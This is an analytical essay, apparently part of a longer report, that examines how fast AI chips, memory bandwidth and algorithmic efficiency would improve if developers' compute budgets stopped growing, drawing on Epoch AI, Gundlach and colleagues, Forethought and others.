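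1/3.41 − 1/5.03 ≈ 0.09 doublings a year

At this rate, bandwidth per dollar rises by about 7% a year, so it takes over ten years to double. The direct fit gives 7.8% for all data-centre GPUs and 5.6% for the fastest GPU of each year. An older study, Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*, found a similar gap between speed and bandwidth across a wider range of chips, with speed doubling every 2.3 years and bandwidth every 4.1 years.

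Nvidia increased bandwidth by adopting high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks memory chips and connects them to the processor through a very wide interface. Its first data-centre GPUs with HBM had more than twice the bandwidth of their predecessors, but they also cost more, so buyers got only slightly more bandwidth for their money.

A fixed nominal sum would therefore buy about 5.5 times as much speed after five years, but only 1.5 times as much bandwidth. If bandwidth were the only limit on running models, a developer on a flat budget could train much larger models but would struggle to serve them. Bandwidth would also limit training, because in reinforcement learning models generate long attempts at a task and learn from the results.

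### Why running models has become much cheaper anyway

Developers can partly work around slow memory. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li estimates how many AI agents all the world's chips could serve at once. (Inference means running a trained model, and an agent is a model that carries out a long task, such as writing a program, largely by itself.) This capacity grew 4.6-fold in the year to the second quarter of 2026, while peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic grew only 2.6-fold.

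The estimate comes from a model of a typical workload, which the Russian technology site iXBT describes in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). Each agent already has a context of 262,000 tokens and adds about 1,000 more with each request. The number of agents a chip can handle depends on its speed, bandwidth and memory capacity, on how fast it exchanges data with other chips, and on whether it can work with shorter numbers. Blackwell improved several of these together, so a GB300 can handle an estimated eight times as many agents as an H200. Shorter numbers help because a 4-bit parameter takes up half as many bytes as an 8-bit one, which halves the time needed to fetch it at the same bandwidth.

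This is growth in total capacity, and much of it came from buying more chips. For a flat budget, the capacity each dollar buys is a better measure. Epoch AI's price data imply that a GB300 costs roughly 1.6 times as much as an H200, so a dollar spent on the newer chip would buy about five times as much capacity for agents. NVIDIA advertises up to a tenfold reduction in cost per token on a similar coding workload, but that is a vendor's best case. Epoch AI's model may also be too generous. When Epoch AI compared its estimate with the measured performance of a large model, Kimi K3, the GB300 achieved only about half the predicted throughput. If the H200 didn't fall short in the same way, the gain per dollar would be closer to 2.5-fold.

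Even that is far more than the growth in bandwidth per dollar would suggest, but it won't repeat with every generation. Epoch AI's model predicts that Nvidia's next chip, the VR200, will have 2.2 times the capacity of a GB300, whereas the previous step was eightfold. Yearly growth is already slowing. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity for agents as those sold a year earlier. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) puts growth in the computing power sold at about 2.5-fold a year, so capacity per unit of new computing power rose by roughly 30%. If price-performance rose by its usual 40%, a dollar spent on new chips bought about 1.8 times as much capacity for agents as a year before.

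Memory hasn't yet held back progress in running models, but it is a reason to expect slower progress once engineers have used up gains such as lower-precision numbers and better connections between chips.

### Would chips keep improving if sales stopped growing?

These rates come from years in which chip sales rose enormously, so they may not hold under a cap. Chip companies pay for research out of their revenue. If AI developers stopped raising their budgets, chip sales would level off, research budgets would probably level off too, and chips might improve more slowly. A cap would then reduce two of the three terms in the growth of effective compute instead of one.

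The best evidence for this worry comes from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) measured the research effort behind it by dividing the semiconductor industry's research spending by the wages of skilled workers. They found that sustaining that rate took more than 18 times as much research effort in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Each researcher contributed less to growth over time, and the industry kept its pace only by hiring more of them.

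Their result allows a rough estimate of what would happen if research effort stopped growing. An 18-fold increase over about 21 doublings means each doubling took roughly 14% more effort than the one before. With a constant number of researchers, each doubling would therefore take 14% longer than the last. If the next one took 2 years, those after it would take 2.3, 2.6, 3.0 and 3.4 years. A decade would bring four doublings instead of five, so growth would average about 32% a year instead of 41%, and would fall to about 25% by the end of the decade.

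That slowdown is noticeable but gradual. The calculation assumes that price-performance gets harder to improve at the same rate as transistor density, which nobody has shown. Price-performance also depends on chip design, and because AI chips are a young field, easier improvements may remain there. On the other hand, the AI-specific gains from matrix circuits and shorter numbers may be running out faster than gains in density did. A flat budget could also pay for slightly fewer researchers each year if their wages rose faster than inflation.

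In Epoch AI's table, quarterly spending on AI chips rose about 16-fold, from $3.8 billion at the start of 2023 to $60 billion at the end of 2025. Price-performance grew by 40–49% a year over that period, hardly faster than its long-run rate. One possible explanation is that chips are getting harder to improve, so it takes much more money to sustain the same rate of progress. A more optimistic one is that the extra money hasn't had time to make a difference. Designing a chip takes years, and building a leading-edge factory takes four to five, so the chips on sale in 2025 came largely from research and investment that companies had paid for when AI revenue was much lower.

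If the delay is the main reason, the first years of a cap would look much like the years before it, because chips from designs and factories already under way would continue to arrive. Sales would also level off at a record high. Research spending would stop growing, but a company that spent the same share of its revenue on research as before could still spend many times what it spent in 2022.

If one developer reaches its spending limit while others continue to buy, chip companies will barely be affected, and the developer will benefit from research that its competitors pay for. The objection applies only when spending stops growing across the whole industry.

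Even then, customers outside AI would help pay for research into smaller transistors and better memory. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all leading AI chips, also makes smartphone processors. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, which make nearly all HBM, also supply memory for phones, cars and game consoles. These customers have less reason to pay for features that only AI chips need, such as larger matrix circuits or faster connections between thousands of processors. The protection this gives research is also weakening as AI takes a larger share of these companies' output.

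### Profit margins and memory prices

A plateau in spending could make chips cheaper for a while by lowering Nvidia's margins, which are high because buyers want more chips than the industry can make. Epoch AI finds that Google's TPU v6e delivers about 2.6 times as much performance per dollar as the average chip sold at the end of 2025. If all buyers could get computing at that price, a flat budget would buy 2.6 times as much, equivalent to almost three years of ordinary progress at 40% a year. The real gain would be smaller, because the TPU's price covers manufacturing and the manufacturing partner's profit but not the cost of designing the chip.

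Buyers have alternatives to Nvidia. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, Nvidia's best data-centre GPU was 5.1 times as fast as AMD's in 16-bit arithmetic in 2017, but by 2025 AMD's was 12% faster. Google and its chip partner Broadcom have also begun selling TPUs to outside customers. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom's TPU shipments rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000. But Del Sozzo and colleagues think Nvidia's software still protects its position, because developers have built so many of their tools around it.

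A fall in chipmakers' profit margins raises performance per dollar only once. After Nvidia has cut its prices to near cost, further gains have to come from better chips or lower production costs. Lower margins could also leave even less money for research, since some of the lost profit would have paid for new designs. How much less depends on whether chip companies would cut research or accept lower returns for their shareholders.

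In 2026, however, a memory shortage put upward pressure on costs. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the most expensive component of an AI chip, and Epoch AI describes it as perhaps the tightest constraint on production in late 2025. A Micron executive called the gap between supply and demand the largest he had seen in 25 years. AI companies bought so much memory that they drove up its price for makers of phones, cars and consoles. By May 2026, memory accounted for nearly two-thirds of the component costs of AI chips, according to a headline finding in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

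With a share that large, a 30% rise in memory prices increases component costs by about 20%. Nvidia could absorb some of this in its margin, but whatever it passes on to buyers offsets part of a new chip's performance gain. Epoch AI's price-performance series can't show whether this has happened, because it ends in 2025 and keeps the price of most chips fixed after launch. The 40% growth rate may therefore be too high for 2026.

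The shortage is partly due to rapidly growing AI budgets. If the whole industry stopped increasing its spending, memory makers could catch up with demand, and prices would probably fall as new factories opened. A cap imposed during a shortage might first make computing cheaper and slow improvements in computing only several years later, when all the chips designed during the boom had reached the market.

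## How fast do algorithms improve, and does that depend on scale?

On a flat budget, better chips would let training compute grow by perhaps 40% a year. Algorithms seem to contribute much more. Most published estimates imply that researchers cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three or more each year. But those estimates come from a period when training runs grew enormously, and some methods save more compute in large runs than in small ones. A developer that stopped enlarging its runs would lose the part of the gain that came from larger runs.

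### Measuring algorithmic efficiency

Researchers can't observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so they infer it from how well models perform for their size. A common yardstick is loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. A scaling law is a formula for how loss falls as a model gains parameters and trains on more text. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, added time to such a formula. In simplified notation,

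loss = E + A / (N × g^t)^α + B / (D × h^t)^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens in the training text, and t is the number of years since the start of the data. E is the loss that no model can get below, because text is partly unpredictable. The remaining letters are constants that the team fitted to the data. If g is 1.5, a model performs as well as one 50% larger did a year earlier. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so the compute needed to reach a given loss falls by a factor of g × h each year.

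MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, reports that the team fitted its formula to over 200 language models released since 2012. The compute needed to reach a given loss fell about 2.8-fold a year (usually rounded to threefold), halving about every eight months. Growth in compute still improved performance more than better algorithms did.

A simpler method is to pick a level of capability and track how the training compute of models that reach it falls over time. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay by Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, collects estimates from both methods. Two of the newer estimates are much higher than threefold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), also by Epoch AI researchers, puts models on a common capability scale and gives three estimates, depending on the statistical method. Aaron Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute,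 used the simpler method in 2025 and got a median of sixteenfold. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) fitted a statistical model and got threefold again.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 3× | 1.5–64× |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3× | 2–40× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | 6× | 2–50× |
| The same, direct comparison of models | 10× | 2–400× |
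| The same, ordinary regression | 20× | 7–40× |
| Scher, overall best guess | 20× | 2–200× |

The uncertainty is so large because developers rarely publish training compute and because benchmarks stop being informative once models do well on them. Comparing a single pair of models can give an absurd rate. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If that happened every month, efficiency would improve by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year. The 2024 study, which used a statistical model, assumed that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, and Whitfill has argued that this could make its estimate up to nine times too fast.

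Ho guesses that algorithms improve tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. This includes gains from post-training, the later stages in which developers teach a model to follow instructions or reason through problems. Comparing GPT-3 with OpenAI's much newer gpt-oss-20b gives a lower figure of two- to fivefold a year. The two models used the same training compute, but gpt-oss-20b does far better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

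Some insiders' figures for algorithmic progress may count the same gain twice. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that the rate was about fourfold a year. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, imagines a company that uses its chips at 60% of their theoretical speed. When it buys more chips, the larger cluster is harder to coordinate and utilisation falls to 40%, until its engineers bring it back to 60%. The company might record this as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, but an outsider would see only more chips running at the same utilisation as before. Multiplying the company's gain by the growth in its chips would overstate its progress. Byrnes is guessing at what Amodei meant, and he stresses that he has never trained a language model and that Amodei knows far more about it.

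### Cheaper models and better models

Most of these estimates track how quickly the compute needed to reach an existing capability falls. A developer at the frontier wants to know how much more capability it can get from the same compute, and the two rates can differ.

One reason is distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. In an early demonstration, DistilBERT kept 97% of the performance of Google's BERT model with 3% of the training compute. That figure excludes the compute Google had already used to train BERT. Distillation greatly reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing capabilities, but a developer with the best model has no better model to imitate. The compute needed for an existing capability can therefore fall faster than the frontier advances.

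A new method may instead save more compute at larger scales. In that case, the developer with the largest runs benefits most, while someone reproducing an old model on a small computer benefits little.

The cost of matching OpenAI's GPT-2 has fallen for several reasons. Training GPT-2 in 2019 cost about $43,000. Seven years later, Andrej Karpathy's program nanochat trained a model of similar ability for $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests splitting the saving into 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from tuning the software to the hardware and 8-fold from better data. Without the hardware gain, the saving is 100-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. The split is a rough guess, but the total doesn't depend on a statistical model, and it suggests a rate well below Ho's tenfold.

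### What experiments can account for

Ho doubts that algorithms become ten times as efficient every year. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years after GPT-2, would be about a million times as efficient, even though the two models have broadly similar designs.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 study implies for 2012 to 2023. They began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component of a system to see how much it contributes. Their test model was a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. The Transformer, introduced in 2017, is the design behind almost all current language models. They replaced modern components with older ones and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

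The gains were small. A newer activation function, part of the calculation inside each layer, improved efficiency by a factor of 1.17. A better way of encoding word order improved it by a factor of 1.44, and moving the step that keeps numbers within a manageable range improved it by a factor of 1.87. AdamW, now the usual procedure for adjusting parameters during training, was 1.67 times as efficient as an older one. Different schedules for the size of those adjustments changed efficiency by less than 5%.

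Multiplying such gains together overstates their combined effect. The team also compared its modern Transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the leading type of language model before 2017, which reads text one token at a time. The individual gains multiplied to 21.7, but the Transformer was only 7.9 times as efficient. An old component probably does worse in a modern model than in the one it was designed for, so swapping components one at a time makes each new one look too valuable.

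The team then included gains it had not tested, using figures from other studies. It allowed a factor of 2 for mixture of experts (a design that uses only some of a model's parameters for each token), 3 for better datasets, and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. The combined gain was 7.9 × 2 × 3 × 1.6 ≈ 76. Explaining 22,000 would take another factor of 290.

### Why a method can gain more at larger scale

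The explanation that Gundlach and colleagues propose is that some improvements are scale-dependent: their advantage over the old method grows with the compute used. Suppose that an old method and a new one follow these two power laws (the numbers are made up):

old method: loss = C^−0.10

new method: loss = C^−0.12

C is training compute, in multiples of the amount at which the two methods do equally well. With C = 10^5, the new method reaches a loss of 10^−0.6, or about 0.25. The old method needs C = 10^6 to get there, so the new one is 10 times as efficient. With C = 10^10, the new method reaches 10^−1.2, for which the old one needs 10^12, so the advantage has grown to 100-fold. In general,

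efficiency gain = C^(0.12/0.10 − 1) = C^0.2

Anyone who measured efficiency while C rose would see steady algorithmic progress, even though nobody had invented anything since the new method.

To test whether real methods behave this way, the team trained LSTMs and Transformers of increasing size, from about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. After subtracting an unavoidable loss of 1.9, the remaining loss was proportional to compute raised to the power −0.067 for LSTMs, −0.089 for Transformers with components similar to those of 2017, and −0.093 for modern Transformers. Most improvements since 2017 had therefore barely changed the exponent, while switching from LSTMs to Transformers had changed it a lot.

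For the LSTM and the 2017-style Transformer, the formula above gives a gain proportional to C^(0.089/0.067 − 1), or about C^0.33. The gain therefore roughly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. On the fitted curves, the Transformer's advantage is about 6-fold at 10^15 FLOP and nearly 30-fold at 10^17.

A second scale-dependent improvement is a better way to divide compute between a larger model and more training text. Until 2022, developers mostly followed a rule Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, which put most of any extra compute into a larger model. DeepMind's study of its Chinchilla model then showed that developers should expand the training text about as fast as the model. The difference between the two rules is negligible for training runs of around 10^20 FLOP but grows for larger runs.

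Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated both effects to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they take as a typical compute budget for a leading model in 2023:

| Source of gain | Gain by 2023 | Log share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM to Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 16% |
| Scale-independent improvements | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360× | 100% |

The total gain over the eleven years corresponds to 2.1-fold a year, and 88% of it, measured on a logarithmic scale, depends on the growth in compute. At 10^16 FLOP, the gain over the same period was only about 20-fold, less than Moore's law would have produced in a decade.

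A factor of 6.5 is still unexplained. The team suggests that better data, improvements it didn't test or errors in its exponents could account for it. The unexplained factor was smaller in the abstract for the 2026 ICML conference, where Gundlach and colleagues accounted for a 6,930-fold gain. A later revision halved that figure. Changing the gap between the two exponents by up to 25% in either direction, while keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP, gives totals from 485 to 35,860. The experiments are much stronger evidence that Transformers gain with scale than they are for any particular total.

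### Progress with compute held constant

*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, uses these results as evidence about a world without rising compute. It reports that the extrapolation gives a 21,400-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency from 2017 to 2025 if compute follows its historical path, but only a 155-fold gain if compute stays at 10^18 FLOP. Efficiency therefore grows 3.5-fold a year with rising compute, doubling about every 7 months, and 1.9-fold a year at constant compute, doubling about every 13 months.

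Gundlach, the paper's first author, uses the same 155-fold gain in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026) but spreads it over 2012 to 2023, which gives 1.58-fold a year, a doubling time of about 18 months. The 155-fold estimate uses the same LSTM baseline for all the years before the Transformer, so almost all of the measured gain came in or after 2017. Forethought's period starts just as the largest improvement arrives, which raises the average. Gundlach's also includes the five years before it, when little gain was measured. Including those years seems fairer if breakthroughs of this size are rare.

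Including or excluding a single breakthrough can change any such average a lot. According to the fitted curves, the Transformer was about 60 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10^18 FLOP, which leaves a factor of about 2.5 for all other improvements. Gundlach's calculation for 2019 to 2023, which excludes the switch to Transformers, gives a 2.85-fold gain, or 1.3-fold a year. Byrnes estimates a similar rate of about 30% a year, or less than tenfold from 2018 to 2026, but he relied largely on the same paper.

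A public competition suggests that smaller improvements can add up faster. In the NanoGPT speedrun, participants train a small GPT-2-style model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips, recording every change and how much time it saved. Gundlach links these records to the original GPT-2 and estimates that the compute needed has fallen 1.61-fold a year since 2019, not counting better data. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so none of this gain comes from the switch to Transformers, which dominates the 155-fold figure.

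The speedrun probably makes progress look somewhat too fast. Participants tune their methods to one benchmark, and the competition's founder expects some of the tricks not to work at larger scales. The speedrun implies a 6.8-fold gain for 2019 to 2023, more than twice what Gundlach and colleagues' experiments predict for those years, but Gundlach thinks the experiments also missed some real improvements.

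### Holding compute at today's level

The 1.9-fold rate is hard to apply directly to a cap because it describes training at only 10^18 FLOP. Forethought puts today's largest runs at around 10^26 FLOP, a hundred million times as much, and points out that the rate would be different at another level of compute.

In the past, a higher fixed level of compute would have meant faster algorithmic progress. The 21,400-fold gain compares an LSTM with a modern model at the scale of 2025, which MIT FutureTech's *[Linkpost] On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* puts at 2 × 10^23 FLOP. A developer that already had that much compute in 2017 and never added more would have got the entire gain by adopting newer methods, most of it at once with the switch to Transformers. The gap between 155 and 21,400 therefore reflects the size of the runs as much as whether compute was constant or rising.

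Developers can't repeat the switch from Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's, though. Under the formula that Gundlach and colleagues use for Chinchilla's rule, its advantage over Kaplan's grows from about 4-fold at 10^22 FLOP to about 130-fold at 10^26. This growth doesn't show that algorithms are improving rapidly, because no developer of a 10^26 FLOP model would still use Kaplan's rule. In a similar example from Gundlach and colleagues, a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers gains 63% a year in efficiency when measured against LSTMs, but nothing when measured against ordinary Transformers, which the team assumes to be half as efficient at every scale.

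Because some algorithmic gains depend on scale, algorithmic efficiency is not independent of spending in the identity that multiplies spending, FLOP per dollar and algorithmic efficiency. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows by a factor of 5^0.33 ≈ 1.7 a year without any new ideas. If spending is flat and compute grows 1.4-fold a year, the factor is only about 1.1. A forecast that holds spending flat but keeps algorithmic efficiency growing at its historical rate would therefore underestimate how much a cap slows progress, because part of that rate came from larger training runs.

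New scale-dependent methods could still appear, and some may already be in use. Gundlach and colleagues credited mixture of experts with a constant twofold gain, but Forethought cites one study that estimates a sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOP and another that estimates a twentyfold gain at 10^20. In both studies, the gain grows with compute. Their estimates differ too much to settle its size, but a developer that adopted mixture of experts at today's scale probably gained much more than a factor of two.

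In Forethought's picture, each increase in compute makes available new methods that didn't work, or didn't look worthwhile, at smaller scales. Reinforcement learning for reasoning may be an example, because a model has to solve some problems by itself before training can reward its successes. Only a few developers have had access to runs near 10^26 FLOP, and only recently, so they probably haven't found all the methods that work at that scale. They could keep looking for those methods under a cap, but few new ones would become available. If this picture is right, a developer could make good progress in the first years of a cap and then slow down as it ran out of methods to find at its scale. How quickly it found them would also depend on its compute for experiments.

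### Would better data keep the rate up?

Ho gives two main reasons for caution about the scale-dependence result. The first is how far it extrapolates. Gundlach and colleagues trained their LSTMs on less than 10^17 FLOP, and the totals for 2025 depend on the curves remaining straight until about 10^23 FLOP. Few people have studied how LSTMs scale, and the team concedes that much more careful tuning might narrow the gap with Transformers. They did find that adding a second layer made their LSTMs worse.

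The second reason is that capabilities kept improving over the year before Ho's essay even though training compute grew little. This is hard to explain if most algorithmic progress comes from larger runs, and Ho thinks better data explains it more easily. The experiments could hardly have detected the effect of better data, because they trained every model on the same dataset and measured how well it predicted similar text. For example, carefully chosen mathematics problems might make a model much better at mathematics without improving its prediction of ordinary web pages.

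Several researchers think data is the main source of progress. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) separately measures the effects of better text and better model recipes, from GPT-2 to the open model OLMo-2, and finds that most of the progress came from the text. GPT-2's training text came from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Newer collections draw on the whole internet, with trained classifiers selecting the passages most likely to improve a model. Beren Millidge makes a similar case in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), though he sees signs that new designs and training procedures have begun to contribute more than they did from 2022 to 2024.

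Gundlach thinks developers gained more from using data well than from having better data. Karpathy matched the largest version of GPT-2 on one benchmark with less than a third of the training tokens he believes the original used. But OpenAI probably trained GPT-2 on the same text many times, while Karpathy trained his model on each passage only once. Gundlach estimates that better text alone, at a fixed size, produced a two- to fourfold gain over the whole period. He finds the case for data more convincing on specialised tests such as advanced mathematics. Adding all the data-related gains to his speedrun estimate raises it from about 1.6-fold to about 2.2-fold a year.

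Improvements from better data may also depend on scale. Forethought cites a study in which filtering out poor text helps small training runs but helps less as compute grows, until it is best not to filter at all. Synthetic data often requires a larger model to write it, and both that model and human experts cost money. Ho notes that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data. A cap that covered data purchases as well as chips would therefore directly slow progress from better data.

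Progress in post-training is even harder to judge. Ho and a co-author estimate that the arrival of reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute, although these models need much more compute each time someone uses them. Forethought considers it likely that such methods depend strongly on scale but says there is no conclusive evidence. Even if they do, a developer with a constant amount of compute would keep the gains these methods have already brought at its current scale, and could continue refining the methods.

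For a developer whose training compute stays constant, a defensible range for efficiency gains is therefore 1.3- to 3-fold a year. The low end applies if progress comes only from small improvements to models and training, at the rate Gundlach and colleagues' experiments imply for 2019 to 2023. The high end applies only if data and post-training make up for everything that larger runs used to contribute. Forethought's 1.9-fold is a reasonable middle value, mainly because the GPT-2 cost comparison and the speedrun with data included give similar rates. At 1.9-fold a year, a tenfold gain in efficiency takes about three and a half years, compared with just over two at the traditional threefold rate.

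## Would algorithms keep improving on a flat research budget?

The estimates of 1.3- to 3-fold a year hold training compute constant, but they come from years when developers were hiring quickly and running more and more experiments. A cap would slow both. Finding better algorithms takes researchers and compute to test their ideas, because nobody can reliably tell in advance which changes will help. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs used 10%.

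### From experiments to better algorithms

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, apply a standard economic model of research, which the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, to AI:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is algorithmic efficiency, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, and ∝ means "is proportional to". E is the compute that developers use for experiments. The exponent λ measures how much additional experiments help. If λ is 1, doubling E doubles the speed of improvement. If λ is 0.5, doubling E raises it by only 41%, for example because experiments that run side by side partly duplicate each other. The exponent β measures how much harder progress gets as algorithms improve. Its role is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the growth rate:

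growth of A ∝ E^λ / A^β

The team assumes that β is positive, which means that ideas get harder to find, as Bloom, Jones and colleagues found for chips. If β is 1, doubling A halves its growth rate unless developers run more experiments.

The growth rate stays constant only if the top and bottom of this fraction grow equally fast. With growth rates measured as the yearly change in the natural logarithm, the top grows at λ × (growth of E) and the bottom at β × (growth of A). Setting these equal gives the steady state:

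growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

If A grows faster than this, problems get harder faster than the number of experiments grows, so progress slows. If A grows more slowly, progress speeds up. Either way, growth moves towards the steady state.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates λ/β for OpenAI at about 0.95, which means each doubling of research effort supports slightly less than one doubling of algorithmic efficiency. After the release of ChatGPT, OpenAI's research compute grew about 3.7-fold per year, for which the formula gives efficiency growth of about 3.5-fold per year (3.7^0.95).

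On a flat budget, compute for experiments grows only because chips get cheaper. If it grows 1.4-fold a year, algorithmic efficiency would eventually grow by a factor of about 1.38 a year (1.4^0.95). If chips stopped getting cheaper, compute for experiments would stay constant, and algorithms would still improve, but by a smaller percentage each year. In this model, better hardware therefore helps a developer on a flat budget in two ways, by allowing larger training runs and more of the experiments that improve algorithms.

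### Researchers don't get cheaper

The simple version of the model leaves out people. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues combine compute with human labour, L:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × (E^(1−α) × L^α)^λ

The same reasoning as before gives

growth of A = (λ/β) × [(1 − α) × growth of E + α × growth of L]

where α is labour's share of the research effort. The team sets α to 0.67 and λ/β to 0.95, and notes that OpenAI's staff has grown 1.6-fold a year. It then asks what would happen to the time horizon, the length of task, measured in skilled human time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. The evaluation organisation METR uses it as a measure of capability. If compute growth halved while hiring continued as before, growth in the time horizon would fall by about 45%, compared with 50% in the version without labour.

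The difference is small because staff has grown much more slowly than compute, and because larger training runs also improve models directly. It disappears if staff growth slows as much as compute growth, since halving the growth rates of both E and L halves the right-hand side of the formula. The team thinks this is plausible because the same investment pays for both staff and compute.

However, the team appears to assign the value of 0.67 to the wrong input. The figure comes from Ho and Whitfill, who give it as compute's share. OpenAI spent $1 billion on research compute and $700 million on salaries in 2024, so compute was 59% of the total. Counting only research staff, and including their equity and other research costs, raises that to about 75%, and 0.67 is the average of the two. Labour's share is therefore about a third. Correcting this raises the 45% figure to about 47%, which slightly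 strengthens the team's conclusion.

The shares matter more on a flat budget, because cheaper chips let compute keep growing while the number of researchers stays the same. With λ/β at 0.95 and compute growing 1.4-fold a year, the steady-state growth rates are:

| Research effort consists of | Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency |
| --- | --- |
| Compute only | 1.38× |
| Two-thirds compute, one-third labour | 1.24× |
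| One-third compute, two-thirds labour | 1.11× |

The middle row fits OpenAI's budget best. Adding labour to the model barely changes the result when all research inputs slow by the same proportion, but it makes the result for a flat budget noticeably worse.

### Which assumptions could be wrong

The compute-only version assumes that no amount of labour, human or artificial, could keep progress fast without more compute. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and defend the assumption as plausible and convenient. Their experiment tested how a model's time horizon depends on its training compute, not how research produces better algorithms. Historical data are little help in testing the research equation either. Compute, staff and algorithmic efficiency all grew at fairly steady rates, so efficiency would look proportional to compute even if researchers' labour had produced all the gains.

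The parameters could also be wrong. Ho and Whitfill calculate λ/β by dividing the growth of research output by the growth of research inputs:

λ/β = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.95

On their logarithmic scale, 1.1 stands for algorithms improving threefold a year, 1.3 for the growth in compute and 0.85 for staff growing 2.3-fold. The result depends on the threefold figure, and part of that gain probably came from larger training runs. If algorithms improve only 1.9-fold a year at constant scale, λ/β is 0.56, and a flat budget supports growth of 1.13-fold a year with labour at one-third. If they improve tenfold a year, as Ho has since guessed, λ/β is 2.0 and the flat-budget rate is 1.57-fold.

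Ho and Whitfill also note that their estimate leaves out university research, which developers draw on and where compute and staff have probably grown more slowly. Counting it would reduce the growth of inputs and raise λ/β. When they used the number of published papers to represent research effort, their central estimates were above 1 for language models, computer vision and reinforcement learning, though with very large uncertainty. Because developers use ideas from elsewhere, a single developer on a flat budget would also slow down less than the model implies, as long as others kept spending and publishing.

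Finally, a cap might change what researchers look for. Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, expects lower returns to research if hardware stays fixed, because developers would no longer reach new scales where improvements are easy to find. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers may have found methods that suit large runs because they were planning large runs. If they expected their compute to stay limited, they would have more reason to look for methods that make better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do. The lower returns would begin as soon as scaling slowed, while redirecting research would take time, so progress could dip before it recovered.

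### How soon would progress slow?

Whitfill and colleagues treat the move to the steady state as immediate. They justify this by noting that, while compute grows very fast, the gap between actual growth and steady-state growth halves within months. But under a cap compute doesn't grow very fast. Close to the steady state, the time for the gap to halve is

0.69 / (λ × growth of E) years

If λ is 1, adjustment takes about six months when compute grows 3.7-fold a year and two years when it grows 1.4-fold. A smaller λ makes it take longer. The team acknowledges that adjustment would be slower in a slowdown but expects only a slight difference, which seems right for a mild slowdown but not for a flat budget.

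One commenter on *Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, guesses that if companies froze both compute and hiring, the rate of algorithmic progress would take around two or three years to halve. Easy improvements at the existing scale would run out only gradually, and companies that had stopped expanding could learn to use their existing staff and chips better. Developers also need time to work out how to use very large training runs. The commenter therefore expects a sharp slowdown in compute by 2029 to become obvious in AI progress only in 2031 or 2032.

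The commenter calls the guess low-confidence, but it is possible to check whether it fits the model. If all research inputs are frozen, the growth rate of A halves after

1 / (β × initial growth of A) years

If growth starts at threefold a year, a delay of two to three years requires a β of about 0.3 to 0.45. With λ/β at 0.95, λ is then about 0.3 to 0.4, so doubling all research inputs speeds up progress by roughly 20–35%. This effect is weak but believable, since many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.

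A flat budget slows algorithmic progress less than a freeze would, because experiments still get cheaper. With the same exponents, and assuming that compute provides two-thirds of research effort and staff doesn't grow, the rate of progress would halve in about three to four years. If λ were 1, it would halve in little more than one year. We can't tell which is right from estimates of λ/β, because the ratio determines the eventual growth rate but not how quickly growth reaches it.

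### AI systems as researchers

The strongest reason to doubt all these rates is that AI systems may do a growing part of the research. Better algorithms let the same chips run more copies of a model, or a more capable model. If these models can do research, they add research labour without any hiring and find still better algorithms. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* argues that once AI could fully automate the research, this loop could make progress accelerate even if hardware stayed constant.

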